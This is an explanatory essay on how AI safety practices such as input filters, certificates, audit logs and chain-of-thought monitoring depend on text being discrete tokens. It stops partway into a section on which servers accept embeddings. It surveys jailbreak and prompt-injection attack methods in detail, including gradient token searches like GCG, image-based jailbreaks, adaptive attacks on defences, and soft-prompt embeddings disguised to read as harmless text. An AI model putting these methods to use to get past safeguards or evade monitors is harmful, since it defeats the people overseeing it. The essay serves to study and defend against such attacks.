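# How AI safety and monitoring practices depend on text being made of discrete tokens

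## What text tokens are and which safety practices rely on them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in text as tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed list, and produces new tokens one at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do agents that write software or browse the web. Their instructions and answers are made of tokens, and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that many recent models write out before answering.

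AI safety practices developed around text. Companies screen prompts with filters, testers look for wordings that make a model misbehave, and monitors (often other language models) read the chain of thought for signs of deceit or sabotage. These practices all assume that models take in and produce text, which is becoming less true. Many models now accept sound and images. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, can feed it inputs that don't correspond to any word. Researchers have also built models that do part of their reasoning in lists of numbers instead of text. Text helps safety practices in several ways, and whether a given practice still works after these changes depends on which of them it relies on.

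### One sentence through a model

OpenAI's help page *What are tokens and how to count them?* uses the example sentence "My favorite color is red." A program called the tokeniser cuts the sentence into six pieces, most of which include the space before the word: "My", " favorite", " color", " is", " red" and the full stop. It then replaces each piece with its number in the vocabulary, the fixed list of all the pieces the model has. In this example, " red" becomes 2266 and the full stop becomes 13. "Red" at the start of a sentence becomes 7738, a separate entry with no built-in relation to 2266.

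*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), a mathematical description of the network design behind most language models, explains why text is split into pieces rather than letters or whole words. Letters make sequences very long. Whole words require a very large vocabulary, and a model that has only whole words cannot handle a new one. Practical tokenisers therefore use common fragments such as "ing", plus single characters so that any word can be expressed. English text averages about four characters per token.

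The model then looks up each token's integer in an embedding table, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. Each row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and embeddings of 8,192 numbers each, so the table contains about a billion numbers. The model uses the integer 2266 only to select a row, which it passes to the layers that follow.

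At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each of the model's 80 layers revises it. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. Attention in these models doesn't use later positions, so the hidden state at " is" depends only on "My favorite color is".

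At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last hidden state by a second table and gets one score z for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum over the whole vocabulary.

After "My favorite color is", the model might assign a probability of 0.25 to " blue" and 0.10 to " red", with the rest spread over the other 127,998 tokens in its vocabulary. The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and at zero the system always takes the most likely token. If the system draws " red", it discards the probabilities and the final hidden state that produced them, and keeps only the integer that identifies " red". The model looks up the embedding for that integer, appends it to the sequence and runs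 again to predict the next token.

The sampled token is the only route from a model's top layer back to its bottom layer, so long reasoning has to pass through tokens. Attention also lets later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones, but this information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. *Tyler* (2026), a proposal for letting models reason partly without words, therefore slightly overstates the constraint when it says that each reasoning state has to go through a vocabulary-indexed embedding before it can influence later steps.

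### Five properties that come bundled

People who call text "discrete" usually mean more than one thing. Text tokens combine five properties, and any of them can be absent while others remain.

Tokens come from a finite vocabulary. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists the vocabulary sizes of 23 model families, which range from 32,000 entries to about 262,000. Sizes have generally grown, from 32,000 entries in Llama 2 (2023) to 202,048 in Llama 4 (2025), for example. A vocabulary of 128,000 entries allows about 10^102 possible prompts of twenty tokens, which is too many to test. It is still useful that the vocabulary is finite, because every vector that reaches the first layer is one of 128,000 known rows in the embedding table, and the developer has the full list.

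Text tokens also block gradients, because a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another. A gradient is the direction in which small changes to some numbers would most raise or lower a chosen score, and nearly all training and most attacks on neural networks use gradients. An attacker who holds the weights can compute how to move the embedding of token 2266, " red", to make a harmful answer likelier, but almost certainly no token has the resulting embedding, so gradient-guided searches over text have to try real tokens near it. Sampling also blocks gradients at the output, because a randomly drawn integer does not vary smoothly with the probabilities. Ordinary training avoids this by scoring the probabilities themselves against the true next token, without drawing one.

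Strictly speaking, hidden states can also take only finitely many values. A number stored in 16 bits, for example, has at most 65,536 possible values. But neighbouring values are close enough together that following a gradient works, which is all "continuous" means in practice.

A token also carries little information per step. The arithmetic for this needs some room and comes below.

Natural-language grounding is the tie between a token and its ordinary human meaning. The algorithm doesn't supply this tie. The number 2266 is arbitrary, and its embedding starts out arbitrary too. The connection with the colour comes from training on text in which people used the word, and further training could loosen it without changing the vocabulary. A finite alphabet of invented symbols, learned from scratch by a model for its own use, would block gradients just as well as English does but would have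 no grounding. Even ordinary vocabularies contain a few ungrounded entries, such as the special markers for the beginning and end of a sequence.

Finally, text leaves a record that people can store and read. The final hidden states for a thousand-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take about 16 megabytes, compared with roughly two kilobytes for the token numbers. A company could store both, so the more important advantage is that people can read the tokens without special tools. An investigator who has the tokens and the weights of a text-only model can also recompute all its hidden states, apart from small rounding differences, because they depend on nothing else. If the model also takes in sound, the investigator needs the recording, not just a transcript of the words.

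### How much fits through a token

A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The vocabularies listed by Kadav and colleagues range from 32,000 to 262,000 entries, which raises the limit only from about 15 bits to 18. Real text stays well below this limit because the next word is usually somewhat predictable.

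Now take the hidden state that the model discards when it samples. In the same Llama 3 model it has 8,192 numbers, and at 16 bits each that makes

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits,

or some 7,700 times the ceiling for a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller state of 2,560 numbers and gets 40,960 bits against about 15, a gap of roughly 2,700 times. Figures like these circulate widely as an argument for letting models reason in hidden states.

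They measure raw capacity, meaning the number of different patterns the memory could hold, and not the information that a model puts there or gets out again. A network does not respond differently to every change in the last binary digit of every number. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the output of software tools into vectors for an agent to use, gives a more careful formula. If only d_eff of the coordinates vary usefully, and each takes B distinguishable values, then m vectors have a capacity of

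m × d_eff × log₂ B.

The same paper adds that the usable information still depends on how well one network encodes it and how well the other can use the result. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly counts only the reliable bits in each dimension. To take arbitrary numbers, if only 1,000 of the 8,192 coordinates matter and each holds two reliable bits, the capacity drops from 131,072 bits to 2,000. That is still more than a hundred times the most a token can carry, and the formula implies that 17 coordinates with one reliable bit each would be enough to match a token.

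In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a single input vector can encode. They froze a language model and used gradients to adjust one input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers (65,536 raw bits), the model could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from one vector with at least 99 per cent of the tokens correct.

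The vector carries less information than this suggests, because the model could have guessed some of the passage without it. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. For passages from old novels, the reduction averaged about 4,900 bits, roughly 7 per cent of the vector's raw capacity. With random words instead of prose, the longest recoverable text fell by half, to 792 tokens, but the reduction was still about 4,500 bits. The limit seems to be on the text's total unpredictability, measured in bits, rather than on its number of tokens.

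The realistic gap for this model is therefore a factor of a few hundred, although raw capacity would suggest nearly four thousand. The lower figure comes from vectors that an outside procedure tuned separately for each text, so it doesn't measure how much a model would pack into a hidden state that it produced and passed to itself. Each step of a chain of thought has low capacity, but the whole chain can still carry a lot of information because it can run to many thousands of tokens. The narrow channel forces the model to spread that information over many visible steps.

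### Levels of access

How many of the five properties an outsider has to contend with depends on what the outsider may put into the model.

When a user has text-only access, such as through an ordinary chat window, the tokeniser converts whatever they type into tokens. The model's first layer therefore receives only rows of the embedding table, and all five properties hold.

Some models also accept audio or images, which a separate component, the encoder, turns into vectors without using the vocabulary. In Gato, a DeepMind system that Phuong and Hutter describe, the software divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network computes a vector for each patch. The user cannot set those vectors directly but can make tiny changes to them by slightly changing the pixels.

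Embedding-level access also removes the encoder. The interface accepts vectors directly, and any list of numbers of the right length is valid input, whether or not it is close to a word's vector.

Someone with full access to a model's weights, called white-box access, has a copy of the model and can compute gradients, read and alter hidden states, and retrain it. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama 3 has this access.

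Auditors already use a different scale, which comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where users send inputs and study outputs, from grey-box access to some inner workings and white-box access to all of them. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues build on these categories to recommend what access outside evaluators should get before a release. Both versions of the scale rank how far an outsider can see into the model. Neither has a separate level for audio or images, so a voice interface and a text box both count as black-box. Input embeddings appear under grey-box access, but Charnock and colleagues describe this as the ability to observe how the model encodes inputs, whereas an attacker wants to write embeddings.

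They also place the raw chain of thought in the black-box tier, whereas examining the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs) requires grey-box access or better. An evaluator with the lowest level of access can follow a model's reasoning only because the reasoning is text.

### Which practice needs which property

The table lists five common practices and the properties each seems to need. These needs are inferred from how each practice works, because the designers seldom stated them.

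| Practice | How it works | What it needs from text |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness testing by prompt search | Testers, by hand or by program, look for prompts that produce forbidden behaviour | Blocked gradients and a finite alphabet, so that attackers face the same slow search as testers |
| Input filters | A word list or a second model inspects the prompt before the main model acts on it | Natural-language grounding, so that filter and model take the same symbols to mean the same thing |
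| Certificates | A procedure checks every variant of the input in some defined set and derives a guarantee | A finite alphabet, so that the input has separate units and the set of variants has an end |
| Audit logs | The operator stores what went in and what came out | A record that people can store and read |
| CoT monitoring | A person or model reads the written reasoning for signs of bad intent | Natural-language grounding and a readable record, with low capacity per step to keep the reasoning in view |

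Certificates are the clearest example of a safety practice that relies on discrete tokens. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Kumar and colleagues proposed earlier that year. It guards against attacks that attach a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. The defence splits the whole prompt into all its substrings and asks a second model whether any of them is harmful. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 substrings, which is laborious but possible to check, and one of them must be the original request without the added tokens. The guarantee is therefore as good as the second model's ability to recognise a plain harmful request. But this reasoning requires the attack to occupy its own tokens. If an attacker instead adds a faint disturbance to every part of a recording, cutting out a stretch cannot restore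 the clean original.

Searching for harmful prompts also depends on text, though less obviously. If a tester searches for a month and finds none, that is some evidence about attackers who are limited to typing text, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who can use gradients to adjust an image.

Schwinn and colleagues noted early that most threat models concentrate on closed models behind interfaces that "usually demand natural language input", and so overlook attacks through embeddings. They asked researchers to state which input types an attack may use and whether it acts on the text or on the embeddings. They warned that the narrower the stated threat, the more likely a defence is to break once someone relaxes a constraint. They also reported an early benchmark by Jain and colleagues, which suggested that filters might work for language models even though they had disappointed in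 computer vision. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish which feature of text would explain the difference.

The thesis to test is that developers built these practices around text, but few of them said which properties of text they needed. This omission is defensible, since a text-only model can be attacked only through text, and stating the obvious properties of text would have seemed pedantic. It becomes a problem only when the interface changes and the practice continues under the same name. If the pairings in the table are right, the change should undermine only some practices. An audit log should still work when audio is added, as long as the operator keeps the recordings, but a certificate that counts substrings should lose its guarantee immediately.

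## Why adversarial text is hard to find by optimisation

An adversarial input is designed to make a model behave in ways its developers trained it not to. A simple program that follows gradients finds such inputs for image classifiers more reliably than any person could, but it does badly on text.

### Small steps and long jumps

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label a cat as a dog. The attacker computes the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to every pixel, makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever raises the score, and repeats. Researchers usually cap the total change to each pixel, for example at 8 of its 255 steps of brightness, so that a person hardly notices it. Every change produces a valid image, and the gradient predicts the effect on the score well.

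Text cannot be changed in such small steps. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, " red" might be at (1.0, 2.0). If the gradient points towards a larger first number, a small step leads to (1.1, 2.0), but rounding to the nearest real token gives " red" again. The next token in that direction might be " blue" at (3.0, 2.5), and a gradient computed at " red" is a poor predictor of the effect of moving that far.

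An attacker could instead ignore gradients and try every string. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ strings of length n. For a vocabulary of 128,000 and a machine that tests a million strings per second, the search takes this long:

| Length in tokens | Number of strings | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 | 0.13 seconds |
| 2 | 16.4 billion | 4.6 hours |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66 years |
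| 4 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 8.5 million years |

The number of possible texts doesn't alone explain why adversarial text is hard to find. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, which allows about 10^362,507 different images, yet attackers readily find adversarial ones. They need to check only a tiny fraction of the images, because the gradient at each one points towards a better one nearby. Text has far fewer possibilities, but attackers can't follow a gradient from one text to a better one in the same way.

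### Using gradients to rank swaps

Gradients are still some use for text. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them by topic. The obvious method is to try every possible change of letter and run the classifier each time. HotFlip runs the classifier once, computes one gradient, and uses it to estimate the effect of all the changes together. Written for tokens, the estimate for replacing token a with token b is

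estimated change in score = (e(b) − e(a)) · g,

where e(a) and e(b) are the two embeddings, g is the gradient at the current input, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The formula treats the score as if it changed along a straight line from one token to the other. It is accurate for tiny moves and only a rough guess for a whole swap.

The guess was good enough for characters. HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of stories by changing at most a tenth of the characters in each, even counting only mistakes the classifier made with high confidence. Swapping whole words was much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each swap to preserve the meaning of a film review, they found only 41 successes, about 2 per cent of the reviews they could have used.

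*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added a check: it used the gradient only to shortlist promising tokens, then ran the model on each one and kept whichever worked best. The aim was to learn what language models already know, not to attack them, so the method looked for extra words that would draw the knowledge out. With these words, the language model RoBERTa judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 91 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent with a prompt that a person had written. The best words made no sense as a phrase, so a person would have been unlikely to think of them.

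### Adversarial text that the optimisers missed

Developers align chat models by training them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training holds up against inputs designed to defeat it. They used three models whose weights they had: GPT-2, an older model without chat or safety training; LLaMA, which had no safety training; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned to avoid toxic replies. In each trial, they took a harmless conversation and let an optimiser choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message to try to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase.

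The strongest text optimiser tested was ARCA, a descendant of HotFlip and AutoPrompt. With its tokens placed after the user's question, it succeeded in 84 per cent of trials on GPT-2, 61 per cent on LLaMA and 8 per cent on Vicuna. GBDA, which searches among continuous values and then converts the result into tokens, succeeded in 16, 10 and 1 per cent on the same models.

Carlini and colleagues saw two possible explanations for Vicuna's result. Either alignment training had made the model robust, or the optimisers were too weak to find the inputs that would break it. To tell these apart, they needed search problems that they knew had solutions.

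To build test problems with known solutions, the researchers first collected Wikipedia fragments that GPT-2 almost always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for instance, the next word is nearly always "Obama". They then put many different strings of tokens in front of each fragment and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. They tried every string where they could and a random million where there were too many. A few strings led to an unusual continuation. If the words before "Barack" are "The first name" and an opening bracket, the model is likely to close the bracket instead of writing "Obama". Each rare continuation became a test in which the optimiser had to find any string that produced it, and brute force had already found at least one.

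ARCA passed 11.1 per cent of these tests and GBDA 3.1 per cent. When they could use ten times as many tokens, ARCA passed 30.6 per cent and GBDA 9.5 per cent.

The brute-force search was easier than a real attack because the researchers sampled strings first and chose their targets from the resulting outputs, whereas an attacker starts with a harmful reply and has to find a string that produces it. The tests establish that the best optimiser of the day usually missed a solution when there was one, but because they used harmless targets and GPT-2, they don't establish that adversarial text for Vicuna existed.

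Carlini and colleagues then repeated the attack with images on three open systems that accept both images and text: Mini GPT-4 (in two versions), LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. The image encoder's vectors bypass the vocabulary, so gradients run from the model's output back to the pixels. Starting from random noise, ordinary gradient descent produced the chosen toxic phrases in 100 per cent of trials on every system. Small changes to the pixels were enough, and LLaVA needed changes only a fifth to a third as large as the others did.

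Mini GPT-4 is the most informative case because it contains the language model Vicuna with its weights unchanged. Text optimisers had succeeded against Vicuna in at most 8 per cent of trials, but the image attacks showed that it could still write toxic phrases when given the right vectors. An image's vectors need not match any words, so these attacks did not show whether some string of text would have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser might find such a string.

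### From a failed search to a safe model

The tests on GPT-2 expose a weak point in a common argument for the safety of a model or a defence. People seldom spell the argument out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. An optimiser searched for a prompt that makes the model misbehave, and found none.
2. If such a prompt existed, the optimiser would probably have found it.
3. Therefore such a prompt probably doesn't exist.
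4. Attackers can't use a prompt that doesn't exist, so the model is safe against adversarial text.

The argument depends on the assumption that the optimiser would have found a bad prompt, and for ARCA that assumption was false. A short calculation shows how little a failed search is then worth. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a bad prompt exists and that none does, and then runs an optimiser that finds existing solutions 11.1 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability that a bad prompt exists becomes

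(0.5 × 0.889) / (0.5 × 0.889 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47.

The failed search lowers the tester's estimate of the probability that adversarial text exists from 50 per cent to 47. If the optimiser found 99 per cent of existing solutions, the same failure would lower the estimate to 1 per cent. The optimiser's actual success rate of 11.1 per cent was measured on GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues expected aligned models to be harder to search, which would make a failed search on those models even less informative.

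A more cautious version of the argument makes no claim about what adversarial text exists, only that attackers have no better tools than testers and so will also miss whatever testers fail to find. This was a reasonable belief until July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Like AutoPrompt, GCG uses gradients to shortlist swaps and then tests them on the model. AutoPrompt picks one position and considers swaps only there, while GCG considers swaps at every position of the added text before choosing one.

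This modest change made success rates much higher. In the hardest test, where the model had to reproduce an exact harmful sentence, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25 per cent of sentences with Vicuna and GCG on 88 per cent. With Llama 2, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3 per cent and GCG on 57 per cent. Both methods used the same models and the same amount of computation per step, so the gain came from the search.

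GBDA and a similar method called PEZ, which work with continuous values and convert them into tokens, scored zero on both models. Zou and colleagues remark that optimising the embeddings is "relatively trivial", but the results typically match no tokens. Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues later narrowed this gap by keeping the vectors closer to real tokens during the search (*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, 2024).

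### Attackers who adapt

GCG confirmed the conjecture but didn't make text as easy to attack as images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models has stalled, still describe optimisation over tokens as "extremely inefficient and close to random search". They point out that the strongest attacks on image classifiers come from optimisation, while the strongest attacks on language models often come from people, who use role-play, long conversations and the tricks of con artists.

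*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) measured how much this matters for 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers, and others to stop prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for the user. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose optimisers with small budgets.

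Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and devoted substantial resources to them. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and an online contest with more than 500 people. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. One defence, Spotlighting, marks trusted text so that the model can tell the user's instructions from everything else. As few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's standard attacks got past it, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

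The gradient attacks contributed least. Nasr and colleagues call them "still unreliable" for text and recommend working with the words directly. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded 100 per cent of the time.

So discrete tokens still made gradient-based attacks difficult in 2025, but attackers were getting around this by searching without gradients. They could do so because prompts can be written in ordinary language, which is also what lets a filter understand them. A person can guess that a model will respond to an official-sounding notice, try one, read the reply and improve the wording. Language models can now do the same. Nobody can improve a pattern of pixel noise by that kind of reasoning.

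This leaves testers without a dependable way to measure defences. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that image researchers have a standard attack, AutoAttack, which largely settled how to compare defences, but that language models have no equivalent. They propose training one language model to write attacks on another, using only the target's replies. They also found that automated judges can overstate the success of attacks by up to 213 per cent compared with human judges, which is a reason for caution about many published figures. This is less of a concern for the results of Nasr and colleagues, who checked their successful attacks by hand.

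Gradient methods have meanwhile improved. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 published text optimisers and asked them to write better ones. Against an open safety filter from OpenAI, the agents' best method succeeded on 80 per cent of harmful queries, compared with 48 per cent for the best published method. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, their best method succeeded 100 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier automated method. This second task was fairly simple, since the attack only had to make the model write one fixed word. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, which suggests that the published methods were well short of what was possible. All of these optimisers need the model's weights.

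By May 2026, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-examines one published defence, treated adaptive testing as "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". Some defences may pass such tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence outside the model that restricts what an agent may do, whatever text the agent has read. Attack success was 4.2 per cent before the attackers adapted and 2.6 per cent afterwards. The test was small and preliminary (n = 3), but the result makes sense because a better prompt doesn't change a rule enforced outside the model.

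### What an expensive search is worth

A developer can accept all this and still argue that most attackers have less money, skill and patience than Nasr and colleagues, and will give up if a working prompt is hard enough to find. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds this argument into a method that gives more weight to how hard a jailbreak is to find than to whether one exists. It considers a novice with less than $30,000 and little experience in the relevant field. Testers estimate how many harmful requests such a person could get answered for a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards. The developer then uses this, along with an estimate of how long novices would keep trying, to assess the remaining risk.

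The cost of finding a jailbreak varies widely between models. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*) assembled attacks from 67 known techniques and tried them on four leading models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. Finding one by random sampling cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts chose the combinations of techniques.

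All four models take in text as tokens, so tokens alone can't explain why two of them were expensive to break. An attacker with $58 could get past whatever protection tokens gave Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues credit layers of safeguards, such as separate checks on inputs, reasoning and outputs. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, including GCG, and say that finding no jailbreak doesn't guarantee security. The two stronger models resisted a cheap, standard set of attacks, which is roughly what the reply about novices requires but much less than Nasr and colleagues would ask for.

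The price of finding a jailbreak can also mislead, because a prompt is only text and can be copied. One skilled person can pay for the search and post the result, and a novice can then use it for free. Developers block prompts that circulate widely, which is why Timm and colleagues rewrote published attacks, but a safety case based on the novice's own budget has to assume that developers block them quickly. Sharing also weakens the argument that imperfect safeguards still stop long projects. If a safeguard lets through half of all requests at random, the chance of getting ten in a row answered is about one in a thousand. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses a simple model like this to suggest very large reductions in risk, while noting that it assumes independent steps. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because the same prompt can work at every step.

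Security researchers accept some defences, such as encryption, that rest only on how much computation an attack would take. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this but distinguish a computation that no current technology could complete from one that a cluster of graphics processors could complete in a day. The known barriers to finding adversarial text are of the second kind, and *Claudini* is evidence that the computation required can fall without any change to the model.

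The barrier is most useful when the developer can see the attacker's search. An attack on a closed model may need hundreds or thousands of attempts, and the company can notice them and close the account. In 2023 attackers could avoid this by searching on an open model and using the result on a closed one. Zou and colleagues used small open models to find prompts that worked on 87 per cent of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 47 per cent to GPT-4 and 2 per cent to Claude 2. Such transfers have become less dependable. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the two transfer attacks that the researchers selected as strongest succeeded 94 and 100 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 but 9 and 13 per cent on GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 4, one succeeded 44 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent.

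The difficulty of the search therefore protects a closed, text-only model against people with little money or skill, provided that somebody watches for repeated attempts and blocks prompts that leak. It is harder to say how much protection this gives. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that testers can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

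The slow search also hinders the developer, whose testers use it to look for faults to fix. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, while the developer would like to know about all of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, concludes that current alignment methods can offer "bounded rather than absolute robustness", and that the results depend on the attacker's budget. They also depend on whether the attacker is limited to typing text.

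## Soft prompts and interfaces that accept embeddings

Someone who can send vectors to a model doesn't need to search for tokens. An attacker limited to text has to round each small optimisation step back to a real token, but an attacker with embedding-level access can keep the unrounded vector and continue from there. A sequence of input vectors found this way is called a soft prompt. Soft prompts began as an efficient way to adapt models to new tasks.

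### A substitute for retraining

In 2021 the usual way to specialise a language model was to retrain all its weights, which meant storing a full copy of the model for every task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, left the weights alone. They put a few adjustable vectors in front of the input and trained only those. If P is the list of vectors, x the text of a training example and y its correct answer, the method looks for the P that minimises

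L(P) = −Σ log p(y | P, e(x)), with the sum over the training examples.

Here e(x) stands for the ordinary embeddings of the text, and p(y | P, e(x)) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after reading P and then the text. The loss L is small when these probabilities are high. Training lowers L by using gradient descent to adjust the numbers in P. The model's weights are used in the calculation but don't change.

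T5-XXL, the largest model in the study, had 11 billion weights, while a soft prompt of five vectors for it has 20,480 numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, soft prompts (usually of 100 vectors) worked as well on this model as retraining all of it. They also did better than text prompts written by people. A much smaller T5 with a soft prompt beat GPT-3, which had over 220 times as many weights but was given only a text prompt with worked examples.

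Prompt tuning also lets a server keep one copy of a model in memory and attach different vectors to each customer's request, so companies have an ordinary commercial reason to build servers that accept vectors.

### Reading a soft prompt

A soft prompt is a table of numbers, so the natural way to find out what it does is to look up the word nearest to each vector. Lester and colleagues did this and found that the nearest neighbours of a single vector were often close in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Soft prompts for a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, often had "science" and "technology" among their neighbours. But the words made little sense when read in order.

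Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this kind of reading can be completely wrong. They trained soft prompts on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and added a second term to the loss:

L(P) + γ × (distance between P and the embeddings of a chosen text).

The number γ sets how strongly the vectors are pulled towards the chosen text. Khashabi and colleagues used 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences, giving 62 texts unrelated to the tasks. They wanted vectors that did the task well but whose nearest words spelled out the unrelated text.

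Soft prompts that performed a task while their nearest words matched a chosen text were easy to find. On film reviews, average accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent, while the nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly. One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89 per cent accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews on a five-point scale about as well as an unrestricted soft prompt, although its nearest words were a line of computer code. Soft prompts whose nearest words accurately described the task did no better than those whose nearest words were irrelevant to it.

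The explanation is partly geometric. Each token's embedding is surrounded by a region of infinitely many points that are closer to it than to any other token's embedding, and every point in the region reads as the same word. The model's later layers can turn small differences within the region into large differences in behaviour. This fits another result, that forcing the vectors to match an unrelated text reduced accuracy by 1.2 per cent on the smallest model and 0.2 per cent on the largest. Very short prompts were harder to disguise. With only four vectors, the nearest words no longer matched the chosen text well.

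All these models were versions of GPT-2, and the tasks were simple, but the disguise also works on newer models and for harmful purposes. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) altered the embeddings of harmful requests so that four open chat models often complied. The altered vectors still decoded exactly to the original prompts.

Khashabi and colleagues had imagined a milder case, in which a company sells a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and reassures its customers by showing them the nearest text, which describes a fair procedure. The vectors might still discriminate against a minority, and a customer who tried a few examples might not notice. Rounding the vectors to the nearest text can remove whatever causes the discrimination, whereas a person who reads an ordinary text prompt sees exactly what the model receives.

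### Soft prompts as attacks

An attacker can turn prompt tuning into an attack just by changing y from the correct answer to a task to an agreeable opening for a reply that the model should refuse to give. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) did this in *Soft Prompt Threats* with four open models of about seven billion weights each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. They left the harmful request unchanged and added between one and 20 adjustable vectors after it.

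When Schwinn and colleagues optimised a separate soft prompt for each request, the attack succeeded on every request for three of the models, and on at least 99.4 per cent for Vicuna. This measure was generous, because they counted a request as answered if any reply during the search lacked a refusal phrase such as "I can't assist". The search took nine steps on average, and they put it at about four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks that search over tokens.

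They also looked for a single soft prompt that would work on requests it had not been trained on. Using Llama 2, they trained one on 130 requests and tested it on the remaining three quarters of the set, where it succeeded on 93.6 per cent. Fine-tuning the model's weights succeeded on 88.8 per cent. The soft prompt also needed less memory and no examples of harmful text.

A reply with no refusal phrase may be empty or nonsensical rather than harmful. Li and colleagues later repeated the per-request attack on 520 harmful requests and counted a success only when two language models both classified the reply as harmful. They scored GCG, the token search from 2023, the same way. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

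| Model | Soft prompt, no refusal phrase | Soft prompt, both judges agree | GCG, both judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 70 | 46 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41 | 49 | 38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19 | 18 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83 | 18 | 23 |

Under the stricter test, most of the apparent successes on Llama 3.2 disappear, and GCG does slightly better than the soft prompt. The soft prompt still does better on the other three models. Searching without the restriction to tokens is therefore much faster and usually more successful, but the near-perfect rates reported in 2024 depended a good deal on how Schwinn and colleagues counted successes.

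### Who accepts embeddings

When a model runs on someone else's server, embedding-level access depends on the software and on how the operator has set it up.

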